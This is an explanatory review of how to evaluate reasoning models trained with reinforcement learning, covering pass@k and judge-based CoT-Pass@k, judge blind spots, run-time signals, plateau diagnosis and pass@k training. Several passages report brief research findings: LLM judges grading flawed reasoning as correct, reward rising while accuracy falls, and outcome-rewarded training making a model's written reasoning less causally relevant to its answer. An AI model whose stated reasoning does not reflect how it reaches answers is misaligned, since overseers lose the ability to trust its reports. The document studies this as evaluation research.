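More capable judges do better but still miss many errors. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) asked nine reasoning models to grade solutions with correct answers but deliberately flawed reasoning. Claude Fable 5 did best, recognising 83.4% as flawed, while GPT-5 recognised 51.6%. Each of the nine models could solve at least 94.7% of the problems itself. On easier problems, people recruited online solved 80.8% and recognised 74.5% of the flawed solutions.

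In one example, a collector has 60 vehicles and twice as many cars as trucks. The flawed solution cites a "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium" to get 20 trucks instead of deriving the number. GPT-6 Astra gave it full marks and credited it with an equation it did not contain. Sun and colleagues used open models, whose internal activations they could change, to test whether the correct answer itself influences such verdicts. When they replaced the activations produced by a correct answer with those produced by a wrong one, the verdict often flipped.

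The errors planted in the audit may be harder to catch than those the metric needs to catch. On four of the five tests, the median solution was between 12,000 and 24,000 tokens long. Later steps may still use the right value after an edit, so a judge could reasonably treat the changed number as a slip. Taşaltı and colleagues did not check by hand how much each edit mattered. The base-model errors that Wen and colleagues print are much cruder. In one, the model assumes that a rhombus is a square. A judge that misses a small slip might still catch a mistake like that. Results from Sun and colleagues suggest that detection depends on the kind of mistake, since most models noticed circular arguments but all did poorly when an essential step was missing.

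### What is left of the gap?

Taşaltı and colleagues also compared two generations of models on four tests, using Qwen3.6 as the judge. CoT-Pass@64 was on average 19.7 points lower than pass@64 for the older Qwen2.5 models, but only 4.1 points lower for the newer Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 models. Raising the token limit greatly increased pass@64 in two of the newer models and left no difference between the two metrics.

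One reason for the small difference is that CoT-Pass@k saturates too. If the judge approves a share s of a problem's correct answers, the formula for pass@k applies with p × s in place of p. The score flattens once p × s reaches about 3/k, and the judge can then reject many more solutions without changing it. When newer models solved a problem at all, they typically did so in more than half of their 64 rollouts. The judge rejected every correct solution in only one of 287 such cases. Older models typically had at most eight correct rollouts on the problems they solved, and the judge rejected all of them in 80 of 116 cases.

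Saturation does not explain the whole difference between the generations. On problems with only one or two correct rollouts, the judge approved 23% of the older models' correct answers and 66% of the newer models', so something in the solutions affected its verdicts. Three other judges, including the original one, gave nearly the same average difference for the older models, but they could all be wrong if they share a weakness. Their verdicts may depend on sound reasoning, or on features that often accompany it, such as more detail or a familiar layout.

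Wen and colleagues found their gap in Qwen2.5, a generation of models that the metric still separates. The trained model's solutions do get different verdicts from the judge, but the audit makes this weak evidence of better reasoning. A judge that overlooks errors might also hide a real improvement. So the claim that reasoning keeps improving after answer accuracy saturates is unproven, though the audit doesn't refute it.

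The prompt can also create a gap of this kind. In *Steepest Paths First*, Lin, Fang and Yan (2026) trained Qwen3-0.6B with GRPO using a prompt that switched off its usual thinking mode. They selected 50 problems that the untrained model had failed to solve in 64 attempts with this prompt, and drew 192 new rollouts for each.

| Model | Thinking mode | Pass@192 | CoT-Pass@192 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | Off | 48 | 16 |
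| Trained | Off | 64 | 52 |
| Untrained | On, with a higher token limit | 60 | 50 |
| Trained | On, with a higher token limit | 66 | 60 |

With thinking off, training raised CoT-Pass@192 by 36 points. But turning thinking on, with a higher token limit, raised it by 34 points without any training. The trained model's remaining lead of five problems could easily be chance. Most of the apparent improvement in reasoning was therefore available from the untrained model with a different prompt. The experiment doesn't directly explain the AIME results, because it covers one training run of a very small model and Qwen2.5-32B has no thinking mode. Still, researchers should give the base model a suitable prompt before they credit training with better reasoning.

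Taşaltı and colleagues propose two checks for any metric that relies on a judge. Its developers should publish how the judge responds to planted errors in solutions whose final answers remain correct, which takes only a few hundred solutions. They should also report the metric next to ordinary pass@k, at more than one token limit and with thinking on and off, so that readers can see how much the judge contributes. The audit did not cover newer models with more than 9 billion parameters, judges that were leading companies' flagship models, or problems outside mathematics.

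### Checks that need no judge

A program can check the steps on artificial tasks, such as the string functions and symbol-rewriting chains described earlier, because their rules are known. Wen and colleagues accept that such tests work well but say they are hard to extend to ordinary mathematics, where a solution can take many forms.

Programming tests avoid much of the problem because lucky guesses rarely pass them. Wen and colleagues cite the AceReason-Nemotron paper, which reports higher pass@k for the trained model than for the starting model for k up to 1,024, with a lasting gap on a set of recent programming problems. Yue and colleagues, however, found that base models caught up on programming tests. Different models and training data may explain the disagreement, but lucky guesses probably can't. Unit tests check only what the program does, so a working program may come with a wrong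 explanation.

In theorem proving, the GRPO-trained model of He and colleagues fell behind the original at large k. Unsound reasoning cannot explain this result, because formal proofs rule it out. This is the best evidence that pass@k sometimes falls because the model has lost correct solutions, even if lucky answers contribute to the drop on AIME. However, those short proofs may be a poor guide to long informal reasoning.

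Another approach is to damage the reasoning and see whether the model recovers. Lin and colleagues cut solutions off partway, changed one digit in the last remaining step, and had the model continue. The untrained model reached the right answer 8.8% of the time. After 100 steps of training, three separate runs reached it 43% to 53% of the time. Adjusting the untrained model's weights to make it write longer solutions, with no reward for correct answers, raised the figure to 17.9% at most. Training therefore improved the model's ability to recover from an error, and the researchers could show this by checking only the final answers.

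It is also possible to measure whether the written reasoning affects the answer at all. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, cut the reasoning off after each token and make the model answer immediately. Let p_j be the probability it gives to its original answer after j tokens of reasoning, and p_T the probability after all T tokens. Their score, the causal importance of reasoning, is

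(1/T) Σ JS(p_j, p_T)

where the sum runs over every j from 1 to T. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Here each distribution has two outcomes, the original answer or any other. Suppose the final probability is 0.95. If it stays at 0.05 until the last few tokens, the score is about 0.71 using base-2 logarithms. If it is already 0.90 at the start, the score is below 0.01, because the reasoning hardly affects the answer.

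A second score measures whether the reasoning is sufficient to determine the answer. Yu and colleagues remove the answer from the reasoning and ask another model to work it out from what remains, once with the original question and once without. If both attempts give the same answer, the reasoning counts as sufficient. The other model only supplies answers and doesn't judge whether the reasoning is good.

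After RLVR on 40 Reasoning Gym tasks, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model had lower causal importance on 19 tasks and lower sufficiency on 17. On tasks where both scores ended up low, a model trained to answer without reasoning did about as well as one trained with it. On the others, training with reasoning gave accuracy 18 points higher on average than training without it. Accuracy can therefore rise while the written reasoning becomes less relevant to the answer.

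Neither score shows whether the reasoning is valid, because a false step can change the answer and a sound explanation can have no effect if the model could already produce the answer without it. The scores can still guide training. When Yu and colleagues added either one to the reward, the reasoning became more influential and more complete, while accuracy stayed about the same.

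## What should be logged during a run, and how should a plateau be read?

Evaluating a checkpoint properly takes thousands of rollouts, so between evaluations researchers rely on signals that training already produces. Each can be misleading on its own.

### Signals inside a run

With rewards of 1 and 0, the average reward in a training step is the success rate on the problems in that batch. When batches are small, it fluctuates because some batches are harder than others. Averaging over a full pass through the training data removes this effect, since every problem counts once. The average also depends on which problems are still in the pool. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) describes permanently dropping problems that the model solved at least 90% of the time. This improved training, but it also removes the highest scores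 from the average, so the reward can fall while the model gets better. Reward can also rise while accuracy falls, as it did for 1,302 steps in a run Verma mentions. Verma advises checking each component of the reward separately when reward and accuracy diverge.

Held-out pass@1 avoids some of these difficulties. Khatri and colleagues set aside 1,000 problems from their training collection and drew 16 rollouts for each every 100 steps, which keeps the sampling error below half a percentage point. But the held-out problems closely resemble the training problems, and in runs with small batches, the held-out score kept improving after scores on outside tests had stalled. A run therefore needs a second held-out set from a different source.

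A histogram of success rates shows how many problems could still raise pass@k at a given k. The histogram is least reliable near zero, where pass@256 is most sensitive. With 16 rollouts, a problem with p = 0.01 has an 85% chance of landing in the zero bar, along with problems the model cannot solve at all.

The share of uniform groups is more useful when split into all-right and all-wrong groups, because the total can rise whether the model is improving or failing. The total also shows how much of each batch still contributes to learning. If 30 of the 48 problems in a batch have uniform groups, the update depends on the other 18. Khatri and colleagues reached a higher final score when they left uniform groups out of the loss.

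Entropy usually falls during ordinary RLVR. Chen, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models*, found that it settled at a low value on puzzle tasks but stayed higher in a model trained to maximise pass@k. High entropy alone does not help, though. When they rewarded entropy directly, a large bonus made training collapse, and smaller ones gave worse results than pass@k training. They also counted the distinct wrong answers, which measures variety more directly than entropy does.

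One can also count solution methods. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to sort solutions to 240 questions by method. For each question, they sampled 16 solutions from Qwen3-14B before training on mathematics and 16 after. The average number of methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, but 12.7% of the trained model's solutions used a method missing from the base model's 16. These methods aren't necessarily new, because a method that the base model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 samples.

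The last common signal is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from the base model's. Training code estimates it from the current model's own rollouts. If r is the base model's probability for a token divided by the current model's, a standard estimate is the average of

r − log r − 1

which is never negative. In the run behind *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, the divergence was roughly 4 to 15 nats per rollout (a nat is a unit of information based on natural logarithms). An earlier version of the code had summed −log r instead. That sum sometimes came out strongly negative, which gave the penalty the wrong sign.

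Even a correct KL estimate barely changes when the model loses rare solutions, because it averages over the outputs the current model still produces. Suppose training eliminates a solution that had probability 0.01 and scales up everything else in proportion. The divergence is then only 0.01 nats, but if that was the model's only correct solution, pass@256 on the problem has fallen from 0.92 to zero.

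### Flat reward, rising pass@64

In this tool-use run, as mentioned earlier, pass@64 rose while the reward stayed flat, going from 0.78 to 0.81 on the bridge questions between steps 850 and 1,000. Batch reward had started near 0.20, reached a long-run average of 0.33 to 0.50 by about step 300, and then fluctuated between 0 and 0.94. The paper's explanation is that late updates moved probability between existing strategies, mainly affecting rarely solved questions.

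The noise could have hidden a rise in reward of roughly two or three percentage points. Each step used two of the 200 training problems, so a full pass took 100 steps and 1,600 rollouts. Random sampling alone gives the difference in reward between two such passes a standard error of up to 1.8 percentage points.

The rise in pass@64 is no more certain, since it amounts to three questions out of 100. Even if the later checkpoint gained three and lost none, two equally good checkpoints would produce a split that uneven a quarter of the time. On the comparison questions the score also rose by three, from 0.83 to 0.86, and on mathematics it fell by one. The reward was also calculated on training questions of both kinds, while pass@64 used held-out questions. Calculating pass@1 from the same 64 attempts at each checkpoint would be a much better test of whether average success had stopped rising.

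### Where is the run heading?

Khatri and colleagues estimate a run's final level by fitting an S-shaped curve to held-out pass@1:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

C is the computing time used so far, R₀ the starting score and A the level the curve approaches. C_mid is the computing time at which the score is halfway from R₀ to A, and B sets how steep the curve is. Take a hypothetical run with R₀ = 0.30, A = 0.65, C_mid = 4,000 GPU-hours and B = 1.7. Doubling the time from 4,000 to 8,000 hours adds 9.3 points to the score. The next three doublings add 5.2, 2.0 and 0.7 points. The last could easily look like a plateau on a noisy plot, although the model is still improving.

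To fit the curve, they tried values of A from 0.45 to 0.80 in steps of 0.005, together with 100 values of C_mid. For each pair they found the best B, then kept the combination with the smallest squared error. They usually left out the first 1,500 GPU-hours, about one pass through the data, because scores rise unusually fast there.

They tested the method on an 8-billion-parameter model. A fit to the first 50,000 GPU-hours predicted a plateau at A = 0.645, and the run leveled off near 0.65 when they continued it to 100,000 hours. A power law, the usual choice for pretraining, predicted a final score of 1.0 from the same data. In three repeated runs of a shorter experiment, A varied by at most 0.015 either way, so they treat methods within 0.02 of each other as tied.

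The estimated level depends on the training recipe as well as the model. In one comparison, using higher numerical precision in the model's last layer raised A from 0.52 to 0.61. Someone who saw only the first run might have concluded that the model couldn't exceed 0.52. Allowing longer answers slowed early progress but raised the final level.

The fit is much less informative before the curve starts to bend. Cheng and colleagues fitted both the S-curve and a log-linear formula, which adds the same gain for every doubling of computing time and never levels off. They used two Qwen3-14B runs, one trained on mathematics and the other on mathematics and programming. Up to step 200, the two formulas were often nearly indistinguishable. When they extended training to step 350, the mathematics run stayed closer to the log-linear prediction, while the mixed run levelled off as the S-curve predicted.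 A good fit to the early part of a run is therefore no evidence that the estimated ceiling is real. Predictions were also less reliable for programming and planning than for mathematics.

A curve fitted to pass@1 also cannot predict pass@k at large k. In the mathematics run, pass@1 on AIME 2024 rose while pass@1024 fell below the base model's. But on BoxNet, a planning task that the base model rarely solved, pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. Adding 5,000 programming problems to the training data reversed the direction of the change in pass@1024 on CodeContests, a programming test. Fitting the S-curve to pass@k itself would make saturation look like a ceiling. In the hypothetical 100-problem test, a fit to pass@16 would have put that ceiling near 73%, even though the model was still improving quickly.

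### One set of rollouts for every metric

Comparing checkpoints is much easier if every metric comes from the same rollouts:

1. Before training, fix the test problems, prompt, token limit, sampling settings and answer checker. Include problems that the base model solves rarely as well as ones it solves often.
2. At each checkpoint, draw n rollouts per problem once. Record the number correct, c, and the number that ran out of tokens.
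3. Calculate all the metrics from these counts, and keep the counts for each problem.
4. Calculate an interval for the change between checkpoints, not just for each score.

Suppose a model solves a problem in 3 of 256 rollouts. The standard estimator gives a pass@1 of 0.012, a pass@16 of 0.18, a pass@64 of 0.58 and a pass@256 of 1. The same counts give Cover@τ and the table of gained and lost problems. The estimate is very noisy at k = n, so it is better to keep k well below n. For example, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) calculated pass@64 from 256 rollouts in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*.

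Drawing 256 rollouts for each of 500 problems takes 128,000 rollouts, about as many as 167 training steps use in the standard setup of Khatri and colleagues. Drawing 16 per problem takes 8,000, about as many as ten steps use. A sensible compromise is to draw 16 per problem at every checkpoint and 256 at the start, at the end and wherever the curve seems to flatten.

The interval is calculated from the change in each problem's score between two checkpoints. The standard error of the average change is the standard deviation of these changes divided by the square root of the number of problems. If the standard deviation is 0.2, a 95% interval extends about 1.8 percentage points either side of the average with 500 problems and about 7 with 30. This accounts for randomness in the rollouts and the choice of problems, but not for variation between training runs. Using a small evaluation can also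 change which model scores higher. Verma reports that a ranking based on 36 samples changed when the evaluation grew to 500.

### Four causes of a plateau

The number of rollouts that ran out of tokens is worth checking before looking for a cause in the model. Khatri and colleagues' starting recipe became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, when more than 10% of training rollouts were hitting the token limit. If truncation is rare and the interval is narrow enough to rule out a useful gain, the counts can help distinguish between four explanations.

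| Cause | What the logs show | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Saturated metric | Pass@1 rises but pass@k stays level, and most solvable problems have p above 3/k | Recalculate with a smaller k, or use a harder test. The curve should rise again. |
| Gains and losses that cancel out | The average is level, but success rates on individual problems move in both directions | Count gained and lost problems, and compare with two sets of rollouts from one checkpoint. |
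| No signal from unsolved problems | The same problems keep producing all-wrong groups | Train a copy of the checkpoint on these problems with partial solutions supplied. Success without help should then rise. |
| Learning at an end | Success rates stay level on both training and held-out problems, and few problems change places | Continue until the fitted curve predicts a gain large enough to measure. If none appears, change one training setting and try again. |

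A plateau can have several causes at once. In the worked test of 100 problems, pass@256 was saturated on 70 problems, while gains and losses nearly cancelled on another 15. So it helps to apply the diagnostic tests to groups of problems with similar starting success rates, as well as to the full problem set.

The third cause is the hardest to establish. Using a larger rollout group may not be enough to find rare successes. Khatri and colleagues varied the group size from 8 to 32 while keeping the total number of rollouts per step fixed, and the fitted curves hardly changed. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* also found that more rollouts per problem did not change the final result. Giving the model partial solutions is a stronger test because it can produce successes where ordinary sampling finds none. If that doesn't help either, the model may lack a skill that the problem needs, or the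 partial solutions may have been poor.

If success rates rise on training problems but not on held-out ones, as in the overtraining study, more varied training problems are a better response than more steps. The test for the fourth cause includes a change of settings because, as the precision example shows, the training recipe can stop a run from improving well before the model reaches its limit.

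### What pass@k can predict before training

Pass@k is more useful for choosing a starting model than for tracking the training run. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen answers that appear in the rollouts, so a model that solves many problems, even if only occasionally, gives it more correct answers to strengthen.

Kang and colleagues tested this on models already trained with supervised fine-tuning. They produced many versions of Llama3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-NeMo-12B-Instruct, scored each version on seven mathematics tests, and then trained it with GRPO. The table gives the rank correlation between scores before reinforcement learning and pass@1 afterwards, where 1 means the two rankings agree exactly.

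| What differed in the fine-tuning | Model | Predicting from pass@1 | Predicting from pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of data and number of passes | Llama | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| | Mistral | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Which examples it used | Llama | 0.69 | 0.94 |
| | Mistral | 0.70 | 0.98 |

Pass@1 was a worse guide because some kinds of fine-tuning raised it without preparing the model for further learning. Training on short, easy examples improved scores quickly, but the models then gained less from reinforcement learning. Repeating the same examples many times had a similar effect.

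Pass@64 can rank model versions well without accurately predicting their final scores. When the Mistral versions differed in the amount of training data and the number of passes over it, a straight-line prediction from pass@64 explained only 57% of the variation in final scores, with a wide margin of error. The Qwen3-4B versions had such similar final scores that there was little variation to predict. Kang and colleagues also used the same seven tests before and after training, so the results don't show how well pass@64 predicts performance on other kinds of task.

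*RL Excursions* found a similar relationship in models at different stages of pretraining. Checkpoints with higher pass@k before reinforcement learning generally also had higher pass@k after it, but they did not necessarily gain more. A 4-billion-parameter model scored higher than a 1-billion-parameter one on the MATH test both before and after training, yet its gain was no larger. Adding mathematical text to the smaller model's pretraining increased the gain much more than a larger model size did. Results from the earliest checkpoints also depended partly on luck, and some training runs did not improve at all.

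A shrinking gap between pass@k and pass@1 can also be a sign of lost variety, but it is not enough evidence on its own. *Pass@k Metric for RLVR* (Yu, 2025) shows that for a single problem the gap is δ − δ^k, where δ = 1 − p and p is pass@1, so it disappears as the model becomes reliable. With k = 8, raising p from 0.5 to 0.9 shrinks the gap from 0.50 to 0.10. A clear fall in pass@k is a better warning sign, especially while pass@1 is rising.

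### Should pass@k be the training objective?

Even if ordinary RLVR neglects rarely solved problems, Yu argues against training directly on pass@k to correct this. For a single problem, the gradient of pass@k is the gradient of pass@1 multiplied by k(1 − p)^(k−1), the same slope that explains saturation. Training on pass@k therefore changes the size of the update but not its direction. With k = 8, the multiplier falls from 7.5 at p = 0.01 to 0.06 at p = 0.5, so the signal fades as the model improves. At p = 0.01, most rollout groups contain only wrong answers, so the large multiplier often has no signal to amplify. Yu concludes that pass@k is useful for diagnosis but that training should encourage exploration by other means.

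The argument holds for one problem but not for a whole training set, where changing the problems' weights can change the direction of the average update. This causes the conflict with pass@1 described in *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training*, which measures, for each problem, whether an update that helps it would also raise average pass@1. If updates that help the rarely solved problems would lower average pass@1, giving those problems extra weight can make the whole update lower it too.

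Suppose a model has a 0.80 chance of solving each problem in one half of the training set on a single attempt, and a 0.05 chance for each problem in the other half. An available update raises the 0.05 to 0.07 but lowers the 0.80 to 0.76. Pass@1 falls from 42.5% to 41.5%, while pass@8 rises from 66.8% to 72.0%, so the update would be made when training on pass@8 but not when training on pass@1. The two objectives would not conflict if the same changes helped both groups, so whether training on pass@8 lowers pass@1 depends on the training problems and the model.

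Chen and colleagues, who developed pass@k training, report that it usually improves both scores. Their method counts a set of k rollouts as successful if any is correct, then averages each rollout's advantage over all the sets of k that could be drawn from its group. With eight rollouts and k = 4, a correct rollout gets an advantage of +1.00 if it is the only one, +0.12 if it is one of four, and zero if it is one of five or more. Ordinary GRPO would give +2.65 and +1.00 in the first two cases, so pass@k training shifts the emphasis towards problems the model rarely solves.

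They tested the method on Enigmata, a collection of logic and other puzzles, using two sizes of Qwen2.5. Scores are percentages.

| Training objective | 7B, pass@1 | 7B, pass@k | 32B, pass@1 | 32B, pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 4.7 | 10.1 | 10.9 | 21.6 |
| Pass@1 | 12.9 | 21.3 | 45.2 | 56.0 |
| Pass@k | 17.9 | 29.8 | 44.5 | 57.4 |
| Pass@k, then pass@1 | 30.8 | 40.6 | 46.8 | 57.9 |

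For the smaller model, pass@k training beat ordinary training on both measures, and a second stage of ordinary training added another 12.9 points to pass@1. The larger model benefited much less. Pass@k training slightly lowered its pass@1, and the two-stage schedule finished 1.6 points above ordinary training.

The smaller model may have been stuck in a way the larger one was not. On cryptography puzzles, the smaller model's pass@1 was 1.2% after ordinary training, 14.0% after pass@k training and 96.9% after the second stage. The larger model reached 95.8% with ordinary training alone. Extra training time may also explain part of the two-stage result, although ordinary training had already stopped improving pass@1 in a separate comparison.

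These results count against Yu's claim that pass@k offers no distinct training signal, but pass@k training still can't learn from all-wrong groups. If none of the eight rollouts is correct, every set of four fails and every advantage is zero. Pass@k training is most promising when many problems have low but nonzero success rates. Researchers should track both pass@1 and pass@k on held-out problems, because this training can improve one at the expense of the other.
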